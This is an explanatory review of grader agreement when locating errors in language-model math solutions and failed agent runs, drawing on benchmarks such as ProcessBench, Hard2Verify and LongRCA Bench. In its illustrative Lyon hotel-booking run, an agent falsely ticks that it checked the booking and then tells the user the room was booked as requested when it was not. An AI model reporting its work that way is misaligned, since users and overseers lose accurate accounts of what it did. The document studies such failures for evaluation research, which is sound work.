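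A reference solution can help graders find errors. The graders for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level expertise and had passed an exam, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers, and still told them to check each step. This made the work easier, but it exposed the graders to outcome bias and could have made an unusual but valid method look wrong.

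*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the second problem in an automatic judge. The judge's scores agreed less with people's when it compared solutions with a list of necessary intermediate claims (weighted κ = 0.436) than when it had only the problem and the correct answer (κ = 0.608). Zheng, Zhai and colleagues suspect that the list made the judge too strict with valid alternative methods. People may be better than the judge at recognizing these methods, but instructions for human graders should still say that the reference is only one possible solution, as those for *Hard2Verify* do.

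### Steps that follow from a mistake

A customer buys two $40 shirts at a 25% discount and pays $10 for postage. A model calculates the total like this:

1. The discount on each shirt is $12.
2. Each shirt costs 40 − 12 = $28.
3. Two shirts cost $56.
4. With postage, the total is $66.

The discount should be $10 and the total $70. Everything after step 1 is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and researchers label it in at least four ways:

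| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step given the ones before it | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Reject everything built on an error | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stop at the first error | Wrong | No label | No label | No label |
| Label carried-over errors separately | Wrong | Carried over | Carried over | Carried over |

Pandit and colleagues reject every step built on an error, because an olympiad solution must be correct throughout to earn full marks. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give such steps a separate label, "cascading error". Two graders who both notice the wrong discount agree on only one step in four if one judges each step taking the earlier ones as given and the other rejects every step built on the error.

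This kind of disagreement arises even when the steps are easy enough for a simple program to check. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026), four of its authors labelled about 700 steps in which a language model evaluated short logical and arithmetic expressions. At least two people labelled each step, and their raw agreement was 87.3%, but κ was only 0.42. The vast majority of the disagreements came after the first error in a solution.

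In one example, the model had to evaluate an expression of the form "not (P or Q)", where P is false and Q is true. In step 2 it misplaced the brackets and turned the expression into "(not P) or Q". It then evaluated this new expression correctly and answered "true", but the correct answer to the original was "false". A grader who checks the logic of each line would accept the later steps, while one who checks them against the original expression would reject them.

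If the graders marked errors at the same rate, these figures imply that each marked about 12% of the steps as errors and that agreement on the error label was about 49%. Errors would have been even rarer if Zhao and colleagues had not deliberately added more wrong steps to the sample. They responded to the disagreements by deleting every step after the first error from their data. The κ of 0.42 includes steps after the first error, so it probably understates how well people agree on steps up to and including that error.

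Graders who reject every step built on an error have a clear rule for labeling later steps, but their agreement then depends on how far apart they place the first error. In a ten-step solution where every step relies on the one before, graders who place the first error at steps 3 and 4 differ on one label, and their raw agreement is 90%. If they place it at steps 3 and 9, they differ on six labels and agreement drops to 40%. If each grader rejected only the step where they placed the first error, agreement would be 80% in both cases.

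The same rule also makes errors look more common. In *Hard2Verify*, 780 of the 1,860 steps (42%) are wrong, but many of them may contain no new mistake.

### Why many datasets ask only for the first error

Zheng and colleagues ask for the first error to avoid having to decide whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number is correct. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the next steps may follow the rules of algebra, and people can reasonably disagree about whether those steps are correct. Each step up to and including the first error builds on correct work, so it is clearer whether that step is correct.

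The convention also gives each solution a single number, such as 3 for an error in the fourth step (numbering starts at 0) or −1 for no error. This lets researchers compare programs that score each step with programs that write a critique. It also saves work, because graders can stop reading once they are sure they have found an error.

When graders label a solution by its first error, a small difference in strictness can move the label by several steps. Suppose grader A rejects step 2 of a ten-step solution for a missing justification and step 7 for a false claim, while grader B rejects only step 7. They agree on nine of the ten steps, including the most serious error, but A's label is step 2 and B's is step 7. If both had rejected step 2, their labels would have matched even if they disagreed about every later step.

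Grading schemes can also use the position of an error as a proxy for its seriousness. The human graders for *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* scored solutions out of 10 and deducted 1 − (k − 1)/N points for a first critical error at step k of N. A ten-step solution loses 0.9 points for an error at step 2 and 0.4 for one at step 7. The study's automatic score similarly deducts up to five points. Early errors tend to affect more of the later steps, but an early error that the solution later corrects can matter less than a gap in the last line. The human rubric limits this problem by counting only errors that affect the main line of reasoning.

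### How often experts agree on the first error

*ProcessBench* is still one of the most informative sources on expert agreement, although its 3,400 solutions come from Qwen and Llama models that are now well out of date. The problems come from four collections, ranging from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for each collection.

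Three experts independently looked for the first error in each solution. If they did not all agree, the team added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution.

| Problem set | First three agreed: flawed solutions | First three agreed: sound solutions | Right-answer solutions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
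| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The agreement percentages exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions across all four sets, or about 46% of everything they graded. The finished dataset therefore makes the task look easier than it was.

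Agreement was lower on flawed solutions in every set, as one would expect if graders can agree that a solution is wrong but disagree about where. The figures don't prove that this was the cause, because the table doesn't separate cases where the three experts rejected different steps from cases where one of them accepted the solution. Agreement by chance is also more likely on sound solutions, because graders who find no error all give the same answer, while those who reject a flawed solution have an average of between five and nine steps to choose from.

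*Hard2Verify* allows a comparison between detecting an error and locating it, but only for automatic judges. GPT-5, the best of the 29 that Pandit and colleagues tested, found at least one error in 93.7% of the solutions that people had marked as flawed. When asked for the first error in the same solutions, it named the step people had marked in only 62.7%. The two figures come from different prompts, and some of the mismatches could be mistakes in the human labels. Newer models may do better.

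Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with an error in the steps rose with difficulty, from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The true shares may have been higher, because experts found it harder to agree on flawed solutions, so these were probably overrepresented among the solutions discarded for disagreement.

The problem persists in newer models, but their figures are hard to compare with these. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 150 puzzle-like problems. Of the 996 solutions with right answers, 66, or 6.63%, scored 3 or less out of 10 for their reasoning. An automatic judge assigned the scores, which also penalize solutions for being much longer or shorter than a reference. The length penalty cannot exceed three points, so each of the 66 must have contained at least one step that the judge rejected.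 Many solutions with a single rejected step would score well above 3, so 6.63% is a minimum for the share of right-answer solutions in which this judge found an error.

### Agreement about how-to instructions

*How2Everything* offers the most direct comparison between agreement on whether a text contains an error and agreement on where the error is, because the same people judged both for the same texts. Chang and colleagues recruited three people online and gave them 200 procedures written by language models, excluding any that required specialist knowledge. Each procedure came with a goal and a reference procedure. The graders listed every critical failure, defined as an omission, unnecessary action, contradiction or vague instruction serious enough to prevent someone from reaching the goal or to make the procedure unusable.

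Graders agreed less on where the first critical failure in a procedure occurred (Krippendorff's α = 0.307) than on whether the procedure contained one (α = 0.593). Because α corrects for chance agreement, having more steps than verdicts to choose from does not by itself explain the difference.

One procedure explains how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. In the reference version, the seller notifies the co-owners and then waits 30 days in case they want to buy the share. In the model's version, the seller notifies them in step 2, a notary prepares the sale agreement in step 3, and the seller transfers ownership in step 4, with no waiting period. Graders who agree that the wait is missing could reasonably mark any of those three steps as the error. Contradictions between steps cause the same problem. If one step is to cut a board into five equal pieces and a later step is to place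 the largest piece on top, either could be the mistake.

The graders' majority verdicts were split almost evenly, so an α of 0.593 means that two graders gave the same verdict about 80% of the time. If α for location treats "no failure" as one label and each step as another, and first failures were spread evenly over somewhere between three and ten steps, then two graders who both found a failure chose the same step as the first failure in only about a quarter to a third of cases.

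In an earlier pilot with 300 annotations, α was only 0.273. Many graders had flagged every difference from the reference as critical, while others had missed obvious failures in fluent text. Chang and colleagues then rewrote the training, added examples, gave candidates a qualification test and chose the three who understood the task best. α rose to 0.593, but because both the instructions and the selection of graders had improved, the separate effect of each is unknown. Choosing graders who share the researchers' understanding of "critical" will raise agreement even if other readers would define the term differently.

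Chang and colleagues scored procedures only on whether they contained a critical failure, which suits their purposes of ranking models and rewarding a model during training. A developer who wants to know which instruction to fix would need the failure's location, but the graders agreed much less on where the failure was.

### The effect of the categories

Agreement also depends on how many labels graders can choose from and what the labels describe. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They inserted an error into a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Two people labelled 500 continuations according to whether the model ignored the error and still answered correctly, noticed and corrected the error, or ended with a wrong answer. They agreed on 97.4% of the continuations (κ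 = 0.93). When Jia and Mu reduced the labels to whether or not the model followed the error to a wrong answer, κ rose to 1.00.

Using only two labels improved agreement because graders no longer had to decide whether the model had noticed the error or ignored it. That question, which is about process, accounted for 12 of the 13 disagreements. The two-way label depends almost entirely on whether the final answer is wrong.

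Whether a continuation is judged to ignore the error depends heavily on how the question is worded. Jia and Mu gave an automatic judge four versions of its instructions, and the share of continuations with the right answer that it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The two human graders used written definitions with worked examples for every label, which probably explains much of their high agreement.

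Even when a program labeled answers as wrong, some labels were mistaken. People checked a sample of 35 continuations that the program had marked as wrong on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and found that 14 had the right answer. The program had misread them, usually by picking up a stray letter "A" from the text.

Merging labels can never lower raw agreement, but it can lower κ. Suppose two graders label 100 steps "right", "wrong" or "can't tell". Both call 45 steps "right" and another 45 "wrong". On five more, A says "right" and B says "can't tell", and on the last five, A says "can't tell" and B says "wrong". Their raw agreement is 90% and their κ is 0.82. If a researcher merges "right" and "wrong" into "can tell", raw agreement stays at 90% but κ falls to −0.05, because the graders never both said "can't tell" about the same step. Researchers should choose which labels to merge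 based on what they need to know, instead of trying several combinations and reporting the best κ.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* used five overlapping categories for mismatches between a model's written reasoning and internal signs that it had already settled on an answer. Agreement between people was 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, which can't be compared directly with Jia and Mu's κ of 0.93.

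Three automatic judges that saw only the text agreed with one another slightly more, with an AC1 of 0.78, but they put 82% of the cases in a different category from the one based on the model's internal signals. They labelled these cases as the model settling on its answer too early, whereas the signals indicated that it kept reasoning after its answer had stopped changing. Both labels may fit some cases because the categories overlap. The judges' agreement shows only that they read the text in the same way.

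Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with people about 96% of the time on whether a final answer was correct, but 71% of the time on the types of error in the steps of 50 solutions. The steps may be harder to judge, the larger number of labels may make agreement less likely, or both. Asking people to label the same steps simply as right or wrong would help separate these explanations.

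### Disagreement about proofs

Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid, because they have to decide how much it may leave out. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. About a quarter accepted it and the rest rejected it. At those rates, two of them picked at random would agree about 60% of the time.

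The argument derives the integral of 1/x by taking a limit of the usual formula for integrating powers of x. The result is correct, but the argument swaps a limit and an integral without justifying the swap. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Most of those who accepted it kept their opinion after reading an objection other mathematicians had raised, so they had not simply overlooked the problem. A single argument can't show how common such disagreements are, and the researchers may have chosen this one because it was borderline. Still, the disagreement shows that expertise alone does not give graders a shared standard.

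Studies differ on how heavily to penalise missing justification in AI-written solutions. The human rubric in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* deducts at most one point out of ten for lack of rigour, such as a missing proof or an incomplete list of cases. Under the rules of *Hard2Verify*, a step that makes an unsupported leap is wrong, and so is everything that depends on it. If a proof claims that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the grader has to check that the argument carries over. An expert could therefore give the same proof a high score under one set of rules and reject most of it under the other, so agreement figures from studies with such different rules shouldn't be averaged together.

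Strict checking takes a lot of work. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues used 52 graders, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The project took more than 500 hours, or about a quarter of an hour per step. Graders could rely on a known answer less often than in *ProcessBench*, because 78.5% of the examples in *Hard2Verify* are open-ended, compared with about a tenth of the problems in *ProcessBench* by Pandit and colleagues' count.

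After the first grading, each solution went through three rounds of review to resolve disagreements. This probably caught many mistakes, but agreement after review doesn't measure how often experts would have agreed while working alone. The graders could also use language models, and if several consulted the same model, they may have shared its mistakes. The three graders for *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* scored each solution separately, but the study used their average score, which would be 6 whether they gave 6, 6 and 6 or 3, 6 and 9.

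Regrading a random sample would be enough to measure how often experts independently agree on AI-written proofs. A second expert could grade 50 randomly chosen solutions from *Hard2Verify* from scratch in about 75 hours, at 90 minutes per solution. If the two experts agreed on 60% of the solutions, by naming the same first error or both finding none, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 74%. Because that interval includes 50%, it would not show whether experts agree more often than not, but it would rule out near-perfect agreement. Grading 100 solutions would take about 150 hours and narrow the interval to roughly 50% to 70%.

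## Finding the error in an agent's run

Graders of written solutions often mark only the first error. But an agent can notice a mistake and correct it, so the first error in a run may not have caused the run to fail. Graders of failed runs therefore look for the decisive error, the one that caused the failure. Researchers define this error in several incompatible ways, and graders often disagree about which error was decisive even when they use the same definition.

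### What makes a run hard to grade

The most obvious difficulty is the length of the runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 recorded steps. In half of them, the agent continued for at least 48 steps after the error that the graders eventually blamed. Graders typically needed 30 to 40 minutes per run. Individual steps can also be long. In the 102 coding runs in *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), a step averaged about 5,600 characters, and three-quarters of the text was tool output, most of it irrelevant to the failure.

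A travel-planning run from *LongRCA Bench* shows how later agents can miss an error. The user wanted a three-day trip for one person within $1,200. At step 72, a search returned apartment prices that weren't labelled as nightly rates or totals. They were nightly rates, but from step 73 the lodging agent recorded them as totals for two nights. It recommended an apartment at "$317 for 2 nights". A second agent checked the budget and approved it, and a third later corrected an unrelated mistake in the food allowance but not the lodging figure. The flights cost $596 and the two nights actually cost $634, so flights and lodging alone came to $1,230, which was over budget.

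Even someone who fully understands this error could be unsure which step to mark. The official label is step 73, where the agent recorded the price of an apartment it didn't end up choosing. At step 74, it recorded the price of the one it did choose. The test's automatic evaluator also rejected the plan for other reasons, without checking the budget, so the run might have failed even with the correct price.

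Logs leave out some of the evidence needed to find an error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failures by teams of agents. Its graders sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used, to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of these failures from the logs alone.

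Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a collection of complete records, and tested how an automatic method performed when they hid parts of the records from it. The method named the same step as the human graders in 30% of runs with the complete records and in 19% without the agents' inputs. Its accuracy in naming the responsible part of the system fell less, from 66% to 56%. People would probably have trouble with incomplete records too, but Chen and colleagues tested only the automatic method on them.

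Graders also have to decide how much an agent should have done about obstacles outside its control. Rosset and colleagues tell graders not to deduct process points for a CAPTCHA, a sold-out product or a closed business, but to deduct them for giving up after a single failed attempt. Either instruction could apply to an agent that meets an error page, reports it and stops, depending on whether the grader thinks a second try would have worked.

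Several routes can also lead to an acceptable result. Rosset and colleagues assume that a user who asks for a table through one reservation site would usually accept a booking through another, yet their list of agent errors includes silently switching to a different source. A grader has to guess whether the user named the site as a requirement or a suggestion. Coding tasks raise the same problem because a bug can have several valid fixes.

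### Four definitions of the step to blame

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable room in Lyon, France, for the night of 12 June, and provides a prepaid card with enough money for one booking. The agent does the following:

1. It searches for "Lyons" and gets hotels in Colorado.
2. It notices the mistake and searches for Lyon, France.
3. It picks a date, but the click lands on 13 June and the calendar closes.
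4. It opens the page of a suitable hotel.
5. It chooses the cheaper of two rates without opening the conditions, which rule out refunds.
6. It ticks "I have checked my booking" without opening the booking details.
7. It enters the guest's name.
8. It pays.
9. The confirmation page appears, with the words "13 June, non-refundable".
10. It tells the user that the room is booked as requested.

Four graders could agree about everything that happened in this run and still name four different steps:

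| Step to blame | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error that the agent never repaired | 3 | The agent fixed the wrong city but not the wrong night |
| Step whose correction would have saved the run | 6 | The booking details would have revealed both remaining errors; correcting step 3 or step 5 alone would have left the other |
| Point at which failure became inevitable | 8 | The card has no money left for a second booking |
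| First visible sign of the failure | 9 | No earlier page that the agent opened showed the wrong night or the missing refund |

In five of the six possible pairs, the answers are within five steps of each other, so a five-step tolerance would hide nearly all of the disagreement.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues have graders mark the earliest unrepaired error, with added rules for teams of agents. If one agent carries out another's instructions and the error was already in them, graders blame the instructions. If a checking agent later misses the error, graders still blame the step that introduced it.

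Who&When uses the correction that would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run after someone corrects a mistake at step t. That mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0,

and when several mistakes qualify, graders should choose the earliest. The difficulty is what happens after step t. Zhang, Yin and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes step 1 of the booking decisive, because a run with the right city and no later mistakes would succeed, even though the agent repaired that error by itself. Wang and colleagues adopt the definition for coding agents, but when they test a label they let the agent continue by itself after the correction. The table follows this second reading and assumes that the agent would fix any problem it noticed.

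The written instructions for Who&When also differ from the formula because graders first choose the agent that made the most serious mistake and then choose a step by that agent. If one agent had handled the dates and another the payment, a grader who thought losing the refund was worse than arriving a day late would blame the second agent and could no longer mark step 3. Graders must also name an agent even if none made an obvious mistake.

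Chen and colleagues look for the point of inevitable failure, the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. They combine this with a principle about responsibility. If one agent invents a fact and an agent responsible for catching such errors lets it through, graders blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until then. *LongRCA Bench* has the opposite rule, so graders who followed each project's instructions perfectly would disagree about every run of this kind. The principle can also conflict with the definition. If a separate agent had been responsible for the check at step 6 of the booking, graders applying the principle would blame that step, even though the team could still have avoided failure until it paid at step 8.

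Graders can mark several points in a run instead of choosing one. *Failure as a Process* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,184 failed coding runs, marks three points in each run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent did not in practice recover, and the first observable sign of trouble. This takes more work, but the three points have different uses. Someone improving how the agent handles calendars needs to know that the decisive error came at step 3, someone designing a safeguard needs to know that the last chance to intervene came before step 8, and someone building a monitor needs to know that no sign of trouble was visible until step 9.

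### Agreement on the outcome and on the process

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, had two people grade each run but did not ask them to locate an error. The runs came from Fara-7B, a small model that operates a web browser, and covered 106 tasks. The graders, whom Browserbase managed, first practised on ten runs with known labels. For each run, they saw the task, the agent's actions and screenshots, and the rubric criteria without scores. They judged whether the agent had achieved the user's goal and whether its process was good enough, and gave a rubric score between 0 and 1. They had not yet seen the verdict of the automatic judge that the study was testing.

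The results for the 103 runs in the agreement analysis are below. The intervals come from McHugh's formula for the standard error of kappa.

| Judgement | Runs with disagreement | Raw agreement | κ | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: success or failure | 21 | 79.6% | 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.73 |
| Process: success or failure | 28 | 72.8% | 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.62 |
| Process: rubric score of at least 0.8 or not | 32 | 68.9% | 0.36 | 0.18 to 0.54 |

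Graders agree only moderately even on the outcome of a run, far less than the near-perfect agreement one can expect on a short mathematical answer. One grader at first approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, because the agent had set all the right filters. But the agent had picked the wrong car, and a cheaper one was visible in the filtered results.

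Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging the process is inherently more subjective than judging the outcome. The ordering of the three figures supports this, and rare labels can't explain the ordering, since expected chance agreement was between 51% and 53% in every row. But the intervals overlap substantially. The yes/no process verdicts produced only seven more disagreements than the outcome verdicts, which could easily be luck if the two sets of disagreements were unrelated. The study is better read as one more result in the expected direction than as a confirmation.

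The lowest figure, a kappa of 0.36, is partly a result of the cutoff at 0.8. Scores of 0.75 and 0.85 for the same run count as disagreement, while scores of 0.1 and 0.7 count as agreement. The graders' raw scores had a correlation of 0.62 and differed by 0.21 on average. These two numbers describe the graders better than the kappa does, because the kappa depends on where the researchers set the cutoff.

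Sharing a list of criteria also made these graders' task easier, because they did not have to agree on what mattered.

### Agreement on who failed and at which step

In *LongRCA Bench*, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science read the task, the complete history of the run and the result of the automatic evaluation. Each student named the decisive step, the role responsible for it and the reason. A role is the part an agent or tool plays in the workflow, such as planner, executor or checker. A language model wrote factual summaries to help the students navigate the run, but it did not suggest a cause.

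For 294 runs, at least two students submitted complete labels independently, which gives 310 pairs of labels. The two students named the same role in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%.

| Distance between the two steps | All 310 pairs | 205 pairs naming the same role | 105 pairs naming different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
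| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% | 8.3% | 18.1% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |

Counting answers up to five steps apart as agreement raises the rate only to 50.3%. Of the 185 mismatches, 31 were within five steps and 118 were more than 20 steps apart. Students whose answers were that far apart probably disagreed about why the run failed, not just about where the same error began.

The gap between 66.1% agreement on the role and 40.3% on the step is smaller than it looks, because a run has few roles and many steps. If graders picked uniformly at random among 156 steps, they would choose the same one 0.6% of the time, which puts κ for the step at about 0.40. Chance agreement on the role is much higher. In one of the five task groups, the final label is the same role in 82% of runs. If the 310 pairs had the same mix of tasks and roles as the final labels, graders would match on the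 role by chance about 30% of the time, and κ would be about 0.51.

Practice seems to have improved agreement. In an earlier calibration round on 100 other runs, the students agreed on the role in 53.7% of pairs and on the step in 24.7%. The definition of the decisive error stayed the same afterwards, but the students improved how they searched long histories and recorded evidence. The two rounds used different runs, so some of the rise could be because the later runs were easier.

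In the main round, only one student gave a complete label for 747 of the 1,041 runs. If those runs were like the others, a second student would have chosen a different step in about 60% of them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reviewed every run again before release, which may have removed many labeling errors, but they did not measure how often two reviewers would have agreed.

Labels this noisy can still be good enough to compare automatic methods. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested this on the 294 runs by choosing one student's label at random for each run, scoring six methods against the chosen labels and repeating this 10,000 times. Their own method matched the chosen step 23.5% of the time on average, compared with 17.6% for the next best, and came first in every repetition. However, a single grader's answer is weak evidence of what went wrong in one particular run.

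### Why other studies report higher agreement

Other collections of failed runs have reported much higher agreement on the step, or have measured it in ways that do not allow a comparison:

| Collection | Failed runs | Graders | Agreement on who | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140, of which 294 had two or more independent labels | 22 students | 66.1% | 40.3% |
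| Who&When | 184 | 3 experts | Disagreement measured on uncertain labels | Disagreement measured on uncertain labels |
| TraceElephant | 220 | 3 people experienced with agents | α = 0.72 | α = 0.64 |
| RootSE, from *TrajAudit* | 102 | 2 developers | One agent per run | κ = 0.78 |

The choice of runs probably explains much of the high agreement in *TrajAudit*. Wang and colleagues began with 500 candidate runs. They removed 88 with ambiguous task descriptions, 48 in which the tests checked requirements missing from the description, and 262 in which more than one test had failed, because several failing tests may point to several separate errors. This last filter excludes cases like the Lyon booking, which had both the wrong night and the wrong rate. The filters make sense for a benchmark that needs one defensible answer per run, but a κ of 0.78 on the remaining fifth is weak evidence of how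 well graders would agree on the runs that were removed.

The runs were also simpler in structure because each had only one agent, so graders could not disagree about which agent made the error. In *LongRCA Bench*, students chose the same step 40% of the time overall and 59% of the time when they named the same role. This comparison overstates the effect of having one agent, since students are more likely to agree on the role when a run is easy. Even so, 59% is well below the roughly 78% agreement that a κ of 0.78 implies when there are around 50 steps to choose from.

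The two developers who graded RootSE had helped write the criteria. One criterion removes a common source of dispute by counting a wrong explanation as an error only once the agent settles on it, not while the agent is still considering several. The developers also had a failed test that showed what was wrong with the final code, which a grader of a web task or a travel plan often has to work out first.

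The figures for TraceElephant are harder to interpret. In the first round, Chen and colleagues divided the runs evenly among three graders, yet they calculated an α of 0.64 from that round's labels without stating how many runs had more than one. If graders chose which runs to label twice, or if only a few runs had two labels, this α could be far from the value for the whole collection. They also do not say whether they gave partial credit for near misses, which could raise α.

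For Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues also divided the logs among three experts, who spent a total of 84 hours on them, about 27 minutes per log. Each expert marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, and the disagreement rates come from the experts' votes on one another's uncertain labels. The remaining labels could contain unnoticed disagreements, because a grader can be confident and wrong. Each expert later reviewed another's labels, which would have caught some of these disagreements, but people are more likely to accept a label they read than to arrive at it independently.

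We can't tell how much each of these factors contributes until someone gives the same runs to differently trained graders with different definitions. For ordinary failures by teams of agents, the 40% agreement in *LongRCA Bench* is the safer expectation, because it comes from more pairs of labels than the RootSE figure and from runs that weren't selected for having a single symptom. RootSE shows that much better agreement is possible when the failure is narrow, one agent is responsible and the graders have already settled the difficult cases in their instructions.

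### Finer labels

Agreement also drops when graders must name the kind of failure instead of merely detecting one. Li, Paik and Sui (2026), in *LocalLSTC*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer. Two researchers with doctoral-level expertise independently labelled 185 runs with any of five problems in how the agent controlled its work:

- It lost track of the current stage of the task.
- It misjudged whether an action had worked.
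- It repeated an action that had achieved nothing.
- It recognized a problem but responded in a way that didn't help.
- It stopped without enough evidence that the task was complete.

Two other labels were for runs with a different failure and runs with no failure. The researchers agreed in 87.6% of cases (κ = 0.75) on whether a run had any of the five problems, but they chose exactly the same set of labels in only 63.2%.

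Small disagreements add up here, as they do over the steps of a long solution. The two researchers agreed on each of the five problems in 85% to 92% of runs. If their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all five in only about 53% of runs. Based on the published frequencies, they did so in 117 of the 185 runs, or 63%, but many of these were easy matches, including 60 runs in which both found no failure at all. In the other 125 runs, where at least one of them saw a failure, their labels matched completely in 57, or 46%.

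The two researchers agreed most on repeated actions (κ = 0.79), which are visible in a log. They agreed less on whether the agent had misjudged its own progress (κ = 0.62), which requires interpreting what the agent took a result to mean. On unhelpful responses to a problem, κ was 0.64, but one researcher applied the label more often than the other, to 52 runs compared with 34. A language model that labelled the same runs applied it to 78. Li, Paik and Sui used this model to label the rest of their data, so their overall failure rate is more trustworthy than their rate of unhelpful responses.

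A study of how to describe agents' behaviour found a similar drop in agreement with finer categories. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) divided agents' actions into 10 types, such as planning or retrieving information, then into 46 subtypes and 120 narrower categories. Two of them independently labelled 20 sentences and reached a κ of 0.87 for the types and 0.72 for the subtypes. This is weak evidence about grading runs. The sentences were descriptions of agents from research papers, which tend to be tidier than logs. There were also so few that changing one label moves raw agreement by five percentage points, and the two had just discussed 30 other sentences to clear up ambiguous definitions.

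### Correcting a step and rerunning the agent

Researchers can test a claim that one step caused a failure by correcting that step and checking whether the agent then succeeds. A similar test works for mathematical solutions, but it is more useful for agents because their later steps depend on how the environment responds.

Wang and colleagues tried this on 30 runs that they chose at random from their 102. For each run, the graders corrected the step they had blamed, for example by writing a better diagnosis of the bug or repairing an edit, without looking at the reference solution. They kept everything before that step, restarted the agent from the corrected step and let it finish. The agent completed the task in all 30 cases, which means the true success rate is very likely above 88%. The graders had evidently identified steps that mattered.

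The result doesn't show that the identified step was the only such step, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, or that it was the earliest. In the Lyon booking, an agent that opened the booking details at step 6 would succeed, but so would one that stopped at step 8 to review the booking before paying. Two graders could therefore choose different steps and both pass the test. The correction may also give the agent information it would not have worked out for itself. A person who has studied the failure and writes "the bug is in the date parser" at step 4 may rescue a run whose real problem was a careless search at step 2.

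The experiment also did not include uncorrected reruns for comparison. Agents behave somewhat randomly, so one that failed may succeed when rerun from the same point without any correction. If 40% of uncorrected reruns succeeded, a success after a correction would be much weaker evidence that the correction worked than if none did. Thirty successes in a row would still be hard to explain by luck, but interpreting a single success requires the comparison.

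Rerunning the agent many times from each point in the run gives a fuller picture. Let V(t) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the state after step t. The harm done by step t is then V(t − 1) − V(t). For the Lyon booking, the results might look like this:

| Continue after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 75% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 0% |

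The wrong city at step 1 slightly lowers the agent's chance of success, and step 2 restores it. The wrong date at step 3 lowers it by only 30 percentage points, because the agent would sometimes have caught the error later. Skipping the booking details at step 6 lowers it by another 35 points, and paying at step 8 reduces the small remaining chance to zero. The confirmation page at step 9 makes the error visible to an observer but does not change the agent's chance of success. Three of the four definitions thus correspond to different features of one curve: the first lasting drop, the largest drop and the point where it reaches zero.

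The similar size of these losses may also explain why people disagree. A grader who has to name a single step must choose between step 3, which lost 30 percentage points, and step 6, which lost 35, and the log doesn't show which loss is larger. Rerunning the agent would not easily settle it either. With 20 reruns from each point, an estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Establishing that step 6 did more harm than step 3 would take about 1,100 reruns from each of four points in the run, before and after each step.

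Showing that failure was inevitable is even harder. If an agent fails in all 20 reruns from some point, its true chance of success from there could still be as high as 14%. A different agent might also succeed where this one always fails, so the point at which failure becomes inevitable depends partly on which agent the grader has in mind.

Cost limits this approach. Wang and colleagues put the price of one run on a coding task at nearly a dollar, and rerunning the agent twenty times from each step of a 52-step run would take more than a thousand partial runs to check one label. Researchers also need to restore files, accounts and web pages to their state at each step. This is feasible for code in a sealed environment but often impossible for live websites, where a payment or an email can't be taken back.

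Chen and colleagues reduced the number of reruns by starting them only from steps that an automatic method had already flagged. This raised the method's agreement with the human labels on the exact step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of their 220 runs. The comparison treats the human label as correct, so the remaining mismatches could be mistakes by the method or by the graders.

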